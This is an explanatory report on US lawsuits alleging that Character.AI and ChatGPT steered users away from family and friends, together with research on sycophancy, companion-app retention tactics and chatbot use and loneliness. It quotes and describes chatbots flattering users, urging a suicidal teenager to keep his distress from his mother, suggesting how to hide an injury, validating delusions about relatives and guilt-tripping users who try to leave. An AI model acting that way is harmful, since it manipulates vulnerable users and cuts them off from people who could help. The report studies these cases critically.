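# Chatbots encouraging users' isolation from family and friends

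## What are chatbots accused of saying about users' families and friends?

Since October 2024, families and users have filed dozens of lawsuits in the United States against companies that make AI chatbots. Most of the suits concern suicide, self-harm or delusion. Several also allege that the chatbot presented itself as the only one who understood the user, and steered the user away from relatives and friends who might have helped.

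The defendants sell two kinds of chatbot. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots that act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot used for tasks such as homework and programming, which some users also treat as a confidant. A declaration of love is roughly what users of a companion chatbot came for, but it needs some other explanation when it comes from a general-purpose one.

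The complaints tend to conflate three things: a chatbot criticizing a user's relatives, a chatbot advising the user to keep something from them, and the user withdrawing from people during months of heavy use, whatever the chatbot wrote. The first two are forms of encouraging isolation, which means saying things that steer a user away from seeing, trusting or confiding in other people. A transcript can prove that a chatbot did either of these, but not why a user withdrew. The cause may be displacement, in which the user gives a chatbot time or trust that would otherwise go to people, even if the chatbot never mentions them. It may also be an illness or a bad year at school.

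Nearly everything below comes from complaints, in which one side's lawyers choose the quotations. No court has yet tested these claims at a trial.

### The Character.AI suits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year, at 14, after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia alleges that he withdrew while he was using it, staying in his bedroom and quitting basketball. She also alleges that the bot, playing his lover, asked him to stay loyal to it and to take no interest in other women.

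That demand is about romantic rivals and does not mention his mother. A character written as a jealous girlfriend would make it even if no one intended to cut a boy off from his parents. The demand is troubling because the boy who received it was 14 and, by Garcia's account, was already seeing less of other people.

In December 2024, two families filed *A.F. v. Character Technologies* in Texas. One family alleges that when their 17-year-old son complained to a bot about his parents' limits on his screen time, it replied that it had no hope for his parents, and that limits like these helped it understand news stories about children who kill their parents. The boy raised the grievance himself, but the bot allegedly took his side and went much further. In the family's account, the bot criticized his parents in extreme terms, but nobody told him to hide anything. His parents also say they watched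 him withdraw.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the case against ChatGPT most worth reading closely, because the complaint quotes the conversations at length and OpenAI has answered it. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) says that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and by the following March was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it.

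When ChatGPT asked Adam early on what still mattered to him, he answered that he lived for his family, whom he loved and saw as "good people." In another exchange, undated in the complaint, he said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother "might love you" but had "only met the version of you you let him see." By contrast, it said of itself, "I've seen it all," and ended, "Still listening. Still your friend."

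The remark is mild as criticism of a relative, since ChatGPT did not call the brother unkind or untrustworthy. Adam had told his brother less, so his brother knew less, and the comparison made the chatbot seem the closer friend. One could say the same of almost any brother. Someone who wanted to help Adam might have drawn the opposite lesson, that he should let his brother see more.

Most of the other exchanges about confiding in people took place within about a week in late March 2025, when Adam attempted suicide more than once. He told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew. ChatGPT thanked him for his trust and wrote that there was something "both deeply human and deeply heartbreaking" about being the only one to carry that truth. On March 24 he asked whether anyone would notice an injury, and ChatGPT suggested how to cover it. He then wrote that he had leaned in so his mother would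 see the mark, and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT called her "the one person who should be paying attention" and added, "You're not invisible to me. I saw it. I see you."

ChatGPT's reply about Adam's mother is harder to defend than the remark about the brother. ChatGPT could not know what she had seen, and it answered as though her silence confirmed his fears. The quoted reply doesn't mention that she might not have noticed the mark, or suggest that he tell her in words. But the complaint cuts the reply in several places, and the missing text could matter.

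ChatGPT's plainest advice to keep a secret came on March 27, after Adam described a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health. It wrote that for now it was "okay—and honestly wise—to avoid opening up to your mom." Minutes later, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room "so someone finds it and tries to stop me." ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." It offered to help him think through "who might be safest" if he ever wanted to talk to someone in real life, then added, "Or we can keep it just here, just us."

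The sentence about "this space" offers the chat as a substitute for being found, which makes it hard to read the request not to leave a dangerous object out as ordinary safety advice to a suicidal teenager, though it could be that on its own. The complaint again omits whatever came between the two sentences. The offer to think about whom to talk to is a point in ChatGPT's favor, and the Raines' description of it as a "gatekeeper" gives that offer little credit. But Adam had just said that he wanted somebody to stop him. Even on the kindest interpretation, it was a bad reply at that moment because it treated telling a person and telling nobody as equally good options.

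In November 2025, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times," Metz reports in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen's death*. OpenAI's lawyers also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life, who ignored him. They also argued that he had broken ChatGPT's terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

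OpenAI said in its statement on the case, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), that the Raines had quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context." It gave the court the transcripts under seal.

Both accounts can be mostly true. The Raines concede some of OpenAI's case, saying that when Adam announced he was going to kill himself that night, ChatGPT answered each message with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and then continued the conversation. Adam had thousands of chats with ChatGPT over about seven months, which could easily include both a hundred referrals and a few replies telling him to keep quiet. OpenAI's count of referrals therefore doesn't refute the replies the Raines quote.

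The count also doesn't distinguish hotline numbers from advice to talk to someone Adam knew, such as his mother. Only the second kind of referral bears on whether ChatGPT steered him away from the people he knew. The claim about isolation would be almost unaffected if nearly all of the hundred referrals were hotline numbers. If dozens of them urged him to talk to his parents, the March 27 reply would look more like a lapse, though it came at about the worst possible time.

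Both sides can also use OpenAI's point about ignored appeals. The moment when Adam's mother did not react to the mark may well be one of the appeals OpenAI has in mind. The same few lines fit both the Raines' account, that ChatGPT encouraged their son to read his mother's silence as indifference, and one OpenAI could give, that his plea had gone unanswered before ChatGPT said anything about it.

Adam's years of suicidal thoughts make it harder to show that ChatGPT caused his death, but they don't refute the accusation that it advised secrecy. He had also lost his place on the school basketball team and moved to online classes because of an illness, so he would probably have seen fewer people even without a chatbot.

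The Raines' broadest claim is that ChatGPT "systematically worked to isolate" Adam. The quotations support a narrower claim, that it made one undated remark about his brother and gave several bad replies during a week of crisis. The full transcripts could show whether there was more. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision on what to make public.

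### Later suits against OpenAI

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more lawsuits in California on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. The plaintiffs say that GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used during the events, was dangerously sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users and flatter them.

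The allegations in two of these suits center on family. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, had been keeping his distance from his relatives in the weeks before he died. His parents allege that when he felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT told him that he didn't have to contact her just because of the date, and that his real feelings mattered more than a forced message. On their account, Shamblin was already withdrawing and ChatGPT gave him a justification, without insulting his family or asking him to keep secrets from them. An advice columnist might say much the same to an adult with overbearing parents, but Shamblin was suicidal, and his mother was one of the people who could have noticed.

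Hannah Madden, who survived, alleges that ChatGPT told her in conversations about spirituality that her friends and family were not real people but a kind of spiritual energy she could disregard. It then allegedly offered to guide her through a ritual to cut ties with her parents. If the logs match her account, this is the most explicit encouragement of isolation in the cases described here, and context would do little to soften it. When it announced the suits, Tech Justice Law listed involuntary commitment, damaged reputations and debt among the harms to the surviving plaintiffs.

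The remaining five suits (*Lacey*, *Enneking*, *Fox*, *Irwin* and *Brooks*) concern three more deaths by suicide and two users who say that ChatGPT drew them into delusions.

In a suit filed that December, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, Fortune (2025) reported. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed Adams, who was 83, and then himself. Soelberg's own estate has also sued, claiming that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. Confirming his suspicions is not quite the same as urging him to avoid his mother, with whom he lived. As in *Madden*, though, the chatbot allegedly accepted a false belief about a relative when it should have questioned it.

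On October 14, 2026, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists them as *Gates*, *Works*, *Hill* and *Habib*. It is not clear that they repeat the pattern. *Habib* concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (San Francisco Focal, 2026), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a mentor, introduced dark existential ideas unprompted and romanticized the deaths of ancient Stoics. Mathias's father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the conversations made him believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Such conversations could estrange a boy from everyone around him, but that is a different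 allegation from saying ChatGPT told him not to trust his parents.

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced *Hill* and *Works* as cases about harm to mental health. That description could fit a user whom ChatGPT turned against relatives or one who never discussed family with it, so neither case should count as another instance of a chatbot encouraging isolation unless an exchange shows it.

### What courts have decided

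The most important ruling so far came in *Garcia*. In May 2025 the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Free speech protection matters especially for claims about isolation, because a person normally has the right to tell a friend "your brother doesn't really know you," even if that is bad advice. If chatbot output had the same protection, a family could hardly sue over it.

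The judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech when deciding whether the suit could go forward, before either side had presented evidence. Character.AI could have raised the point again later. The judge also allowed the company to assert the First Amendment rights of its users, who have an interest in receiving what the chatbot writes. Tech Justice Law probably overstates the decision when it reads it as holding that the outputs are not protected speech because they lack the human intention that expression requires.

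The same ruling treated the chatbot as a product. This lets plaintiffs claim a design defect, meaning that the way the maker designed the product made it unreasonably dangerous. A plaintiff who proves a defect under strict liability doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims were aimed at design features.

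The isolation claims are an awkward fit for the argument that a chatbot is a defective product. Their evidence is a set of sentences about mothers and brothers, which look more like expression than like a product defect. So the plaintiffs argue that the chatbot's design produced the sentences. The Raines, for instance, attribute ChatGPT's replies to features such as persistent memory, displays of human-like empathy and a tendency to prolong conversations. To win on this theory, they will have to connect those features to the replies, and the replies to what Adam did.

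In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states, so *Garcia* will not resolve these questions. The May 2025 decision remains one federal trial judge's view at an early stage of the case. California's state courts, where most of the cases against OpenAI are pending, may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

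On February 3, 2026, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026) granted a petition to coordinate those California cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, which puts similar suits from different counties before one judge. The proceeding began with twelve cases, including *Raine*, *Shamblin* and *Madden*. Later that month, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) told readers to expect many more cases and asked them to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. By December 1, there were 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal. The suit by Soelberg's estate is in federal court, where a judge ruled in April 2026 that it could continue alongside the state case, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

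The main legal dispute in the coordinated proceeding is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The families argue that OpenAI chose to favor emotional intimacy over safety, and that this choice is a product defect. Losing this dispute would weaken their cases but not end them, because the Raines and others also plead negligence, which applies to services too. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have set a trial date in *Raine* or ruled on whether ChatGPT's words about Adam's family contributed to his death.

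## Why would a chatbot steer a user away from other people?

Researchers and OpenAI itself have described ways a chatbot can produce replies like those in *Raine* without anyone at the company intending to isolate a boy from his family. The plaintiffs allege that companies built their products to make users dependent. These explanations overlap, and a single reply can have several causes.

### Sycophancy

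After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further by scoring its answers and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Part of the score can come from users' approval. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so this training can make a model too agreeable. If a user thinks her mother is unfair, agreeing with her means siding against her mother.

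Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that her mother has read her messages, and it replies that anyone would feel hurt by that. She says her mother never listens, and it replies that she deserves to be heard. She asks whether she has to admit that she is failing chemistry, and it says she can wait until she feels safe. When she says this is the only place she can talk, it says it is glad she has somewhere to be honest. A kind aunt might say any one of these things, but together they imply that the girl's mother is intrusive, doesn't listen and isn't safe to confide in, and that the chatbot is safe. An aunt would also know the mother and would probably ask at some point why she had read the messages.

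OpenAI has described how rewarding user approval can push a model in this direction. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that it began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions." The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The few users who tried the model before launch liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead.

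This episode shows that the mechanism is real and that OpenAI's checks could miss it, but it can't explain the replies to Adam Raine quoted from March 2025, because the update came out a month later. The company says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while," so the problem did not begin with the April update.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has found a similar pattern in its users' ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or in which the user handed important personal decisions to Claude, got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies in place of human raters during training. They wrote prompts meant to draw Claude into such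 interactions and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies. Its choices were about as bad as random ones, so the preference model was a better guide than users' approval but didn't correct the problem.

Sycophancy can isolate users without anyone intending it, if a developer rewards a chatbot for winning users' approval without checking what they are approving of. Since May 2025, though, it has been hard for OpenAI to claim that it couldn't have foreseen this result.

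### Persona and role-play

A companion chatbot may also demand loyalty because it is playing a character who would, as the bot playing Sewell Setzer's lover allegedly did. Someone may have intended the character to be jealous, but that could have been another user who wanted melodrama, since users have created millions of the characters on Character.AI. The company decides which characters to allow and who can talk to them.

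Role-play can also begin as work. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who had a chatbot play a recurring character while they wrote a screenplay together. The user became attached to the character and fell in love after the chatbot wrote love letters in that role.

In April 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media published *AI Companions Decoded*, which announced risk assessments of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion apps, done with Brainstorm, a mental health lab at Stanford's medical school. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025), later given to the Senate, says the organization's testers use accounts set up to look like teenagers'. In one test, a researcher posing as a teenage girl told her companion that she was hearing voices, and it went on to say that a trip in the woods "just the two of us" sounded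 like a fun adventure (Stanford Medicine, 2025). CSBA's summary for school boards, *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors*, says that companions "readily supported" testers in ignoring their parents or moving out without a plan. Fortune (2025) reported that the companions also routinely claimed to be real and to have feelings, despite the apps' disclaimers.

If an app gives such a reply to an adult posing as a teenager, a safeguard is missing or weak. But "readily" is not a rate, because the testers chose what to say and were looking for harmful replies. Their tests can't show how often real teenagers say similar things, or whether a real 14-year-old would take the advice. They may also miss problems that appear only after months of use, because a tester has no long history with the companion.

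### Memory and long conversations

A chatbot's next reply depends on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If fifty messages have treated the user's mother as an adversary, a reply defending her would not fit. Memory features extend this influence to later chats by carrying details over. They also let a chatbot claim, with some truth, that it knows things the user's family doesn't, as ChatGPT did when it compared itself with Adam Raine's brother. OpenAI says memory has made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

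Safeguards can weaken at the same time. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer its safeguards should have prevented. This would help explain how a chatbot could refer Adam to help many times and still give him the replies his parents quote. But the example is about suicide, and OpenAI did not say whether encouragement to talk to family weakens in the same way. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates meant to catch risk that builds up over time.

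Long conversations also tend to be more intimate. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, once either side had expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. It's unclear from the logs whether romance keeps people talking or people who are settling in for a long talk are more likely to turn romantic.

Of the proposed causes, the weakening of safeguards depends least on intent, because it is an engineering failure. But companies do choose to add memory and to let a conversation run for thousands of messages.

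### Engagement optimization

Companion apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so their makers have a reason to design or train them to increase how often and how long people use them, a practice called engagement optimization. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two coders judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty for leaving.

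They found such answers to 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps.

The researchers then tested whether these lines work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. Each participant got one of six replies and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

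| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| A protest that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't given an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
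| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Of the manipulative replies, "I exist solely for you" is the closest to what the families describe, and it kept people in the conversation for the least extra time. The reply that kept them longest was a teaser that makes no claim on the user's loyalty. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three quarters of the users had repeated that they were leaving. In a further experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more likely to say they would quit the app, and needy or coercive ones had the strongest effect.

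A company that cared only about engagement would therefore have little reason to write clingy lines, at least for adults who met the companion 15 minutes ago. A lonely teenager who has used it for months might react very differently. It is also unclear why the apps produce these lines. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, so when a character grabs the user's arm, that may be part of its persona rather than a retention strategy.

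Sycophancy may be the better way to keep people coming back. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes a three-week experiment in which people assigned to more sycophantic chatbots were more likely to return to them, and ended up less satisfied with their in-person contact. If so, a company could isolate users by pursuing engagement, without intending that effect or asking for a possessive chatbot.

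### How often does it happen?

Studies of real conversations avoid the problem of testers choosing the prompts. None of those described here counts how often a chatbot disparages a user's family or friends, but two measure something similar.

Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to analyze 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. In some of the severe cases, which closely resemble the complaints, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side and told users to leave or block them.

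The 8% includes other things besides turning people against their partners, such as Claude writing a user's romantic messages word for word. Some of the partners may well have been abusive, in which case "leave" could be good advice, and the classifiers had no way to tell which ones were. Users often asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong." In some of the conversations where users depended most heavily on Claude, it recommended other sources of support, but the users avoided them.

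Moore and colleagues studied a much smaller and more troubled group, 19 people whose logs contain 391,562 messages. All had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or had relatives who reported it for them, and many came from a support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. This included claiming to understand the user as nobody else does, but the total is a poor measure of isolation because it also counts habits like summarizing the user's message back to them. In one case, a user who believed that the chatbot was sentient brought it articles and accounts from people the user knew, as evidence against this. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress. The chatbot was encouraging isolation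 in this case, but a sample of people who were already harmed can't show how common that is.

Newer models do better on a test built from real users' messages. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models 969 opening messages and checked the replies for nine kinds of behavior, including flattery and pretending to have a human life. One is "human relationship replacement," in which a model offers itself as a source of comfort or a substitute for people when a user is distressed or having trouble with a relationship. Across all the models, 63% of replies failed this check.

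That number sounds worse than it is. The researchers kept a check only if at least one of three older models had failed it on that message, so the test contains only hard cases. The definition is also strict, since a chatbot can break the rule by offering comfort, even if it says nothing against the user's family.

Comparisons between models are more useful. Across all nine behaviors, the share of checks that xAI's Grok failed fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months. Among other models released in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%. Giving one Claude model more time to reason made almost no difference, which suggests that the failures come from what developers train for rather than a lack of ability. Huang and colleagues also tested conversations of two to five turns. Every model they compared failed at least one check in a larger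 share of these conversations than of single messages. Part of the increase occurs because more replies give a model more chances to fail. The conversations in the lawsuits were also much longer than five turns.

### Was dependency designed in?

OpenAI, which the families accuse of putting intimacy before safety, wrote in an August 2025 statement, "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention," and said that it doesn't measure success by time spent. But its account of the GPT-4o update lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at when it tries out a new model on users. OpenAI can look at usage without trying to maximize it, but usage could still influence which model it releases.

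A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. A jury would probably remember that phrase, but companies call many things competition, and the phrase doesn't show that anyone trained the model to compete by criticizing a user's family.

To prove that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users dependent, the plaintiffs would need internal records showing that staff chose between versions by how much people used them or how attached people became to them. They would also need to show that the company released the chosen version despite a warning that it made users dependent. OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers in April 2025 is a partial example, but the testers complained only vaguely about how the model felt, and the company withdrew the update within days.

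A design-defect claim doesn't require proof of intent. The most useful evidence for one might be an experiment that reruns the conversations in the complaints on the same model, without memory or with a less intimate style, to see whether the replies about family change. The plaintiffs can also point to Flourish, a companion chatbot that in 2025 accepted users' goodbyes without pressing them to stay. Grok's improvement shows that a developer can change this kind of behavior a great deal, but a model from September 2026 is weak evidence of what OpenAI could have built when Adam Raine was using ChatGPT.

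## Do people who confide in chatbots see less of other people?

To find out whether chatbots displace contact with other people, researchers would need to know how much time people spent with others before and after they started using one, and have the same figures for similar people who never did. Almost no study has all of this data. Many ask only how lonely people feel, which is not a reliable measure of how much time they spend with others.

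The comparison matters because people who are already lonely have more reason to talk to a chatbot. An early survey found that students who used the companion app Replika were lonelier than the average student. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) object in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that such results can't show how the app affected them because of a likely selection effect, meaning the students may have been lonely before they installed it.

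Surveying the same people twice helps, but it may not show whether chatbot use led them to see less of other people or the reverse. Suppose a student's roommate moves out in October, and by December the student is talking to a chatbot every night. Surveys in September and December would show more chatbot use and less company, even though losing company caused the chatbot use. Researchers usually address this problem with a randomized trial, in which they randomly assign who uses a chatbot or which kind each person uses. Each group then has similar numbers of people who are lonely or about to lose a roommate.

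### Heavy use and short-term relief

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss anything they liked, set personal topics such as what they were grateful for, or set impersonal topics. By the end, people who had spent more time per day with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable each person had been at the start.

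That link is only a correlation, because participants chose how much time to spend on ChatGPT. Their averages ranged from one minute a day to almost 28. Someone with an empty evening has more time for ChatGPT. The adjustment accounts for differences that existed on the first day, but not for later changes, such as a breakup in the second week.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across the whole sample, socializing and loneliness both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The randomized comparisons showed little about contact with people. Participants who used the expressive voice socialized slightly more than those who used text, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

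Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest the opposite. They measured people's loneliness before and after a session with a companion chatbot. One session reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the chatbot continued to reduce loneliness over a week. The best explanation they found was that the chatbot made people feel heard.

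Both results can be true, because De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt after a chat, while Fang and colleagues asked how much people socialized over a month. Loneliness is unpleasant, which pushes people to look for company. If a chatbot relieves it, the user may not bother to call a friend, so the relief could itself be why contact falls. The effect also depends on what the user would otherwise have done, since chatting may be better than watching YouTube alone but worse than going out.

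### Following users for longer

Two Stanford-led studies looked at Character.AI users. The first, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 American adults. Only 12% said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner." People with fewer close contacts were slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason. Those who named it reported lower well-being, whereas intensive use in general went with higher well-being.

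Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show which came first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may get into the habit of turning to chatbots when they could turn to people, or that people who already feel worse may seek companionship from chatbots and use them heavily. They found that companionship use didn't make up for a small social circle. Users with few close contacts had lower well-being whether or not they used the app for company.

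For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with others in person. The link was modest. Someone whose use was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) above average spent about a sixth of a standard deviation less time with people.

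The title says that companionship "predicts" lower well-being "through" lower human interaction, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so nobody knows whether it had fallen. Someone who had always seen few people would give the same answers as someone who had dropped their friends for a chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original participants also didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform, and the heaviest users were less likely to come back. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could only use what they knew about the people who left.

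Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots socially more often. Social use of chatbots also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it didn't predict a drop on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Less connected people do seem more likely to turn to chatbots. The evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier is weaker, and it concerns how people felt, not how often they saw others.

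### Warmer and more flattering chatbots

If chatbots isolate people by acting like friends, a friendlier chatbot should isolate them more. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this in the largest of the trials described here, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered one model's internal activity to make five versions of it. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and acted as though it cared about the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

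The warm versions created attachment. People assigned to them were sadder when conversations ended, by six points on a 100-point scale, and more interested in having an AI companion in the future. But their social health, a score that combined loneliness with social connection, was no worse than that of people assigned to the cold versions. The estimated effect was slightly positive, and the margin of error allows for only a very small average harm. However, a month is short, and ten minutes a day is far less than the hours described in the lawsuits. The study also mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it would miss any harm that both did equally.

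Flattery had a different effect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) apparently reports the three-week experiment mentioned earlier, which assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. People who had the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as people who had the neutral one. They were slightly less satisfied with their real-world interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They also became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to close friends and family.

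In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had just talked through a problem with the sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already discussed the problem enough. This partly supports the idea that relief from talking to a chatbot can replace a phone call to someone close, but the experiment measured what people expected, not whom they called.

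In an experiment with 1,099 people, they also tested whether a chatbot that sides with a user in a quarrel leaves the user thinking worse of the other person. Participants blamed the other person no more after one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot than after one with the neutral chatbot. This is evidence against the simplest version of the sycophancy explanation, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect over months of conversation.

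### What happens when people give up AI

The best evidence on contact with people comes from a trial by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 people in the United States who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and paid about half to stop using AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

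This design has an advantage over trials that give people a chatbot and follow them for a month, because existing users already have habits that may take longer than that to form, such as asking ChatGPT before asking a colleague. The people who had to stop were also chosen at random, so differences between the groups can't come from lonely people choosing to use AI more.

Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the group that stopped for two weeks. That would move a person at the median to about the 46th percentile, a change few people would notice in themselves. In-person interactions rose by more, close to a fifth of a standard deviation. Two weeks after the trial ended, the people who had given up AI for longer were still less lonely, although about three in ten participants did not answer that survey. That group's mood and general well-being were no better.

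The result for hours spent with people is weaker than Zhao and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that time spent socializing increased significantly. Over the full two weeks, the difference between the groups could have been chance (p = 0.08). The gap did clearly widen from day to day, so a longer trial might have found a larger effect, though the gap might also have leveled off.

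Most of these participants were not confiding in ChatGPT. About 84% said they used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Giving it up may have brought them more company because ChatGPT had displaced practical requests to other people. Some wrote that they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Someone who asks ChatGPT how long to roast a chicken doesn't phone their father to ask, and the call might have moved on to other subjects. But only about 8% of the written answers mentioned turning to people for help in this way, and 42% reported little or no change in social life.

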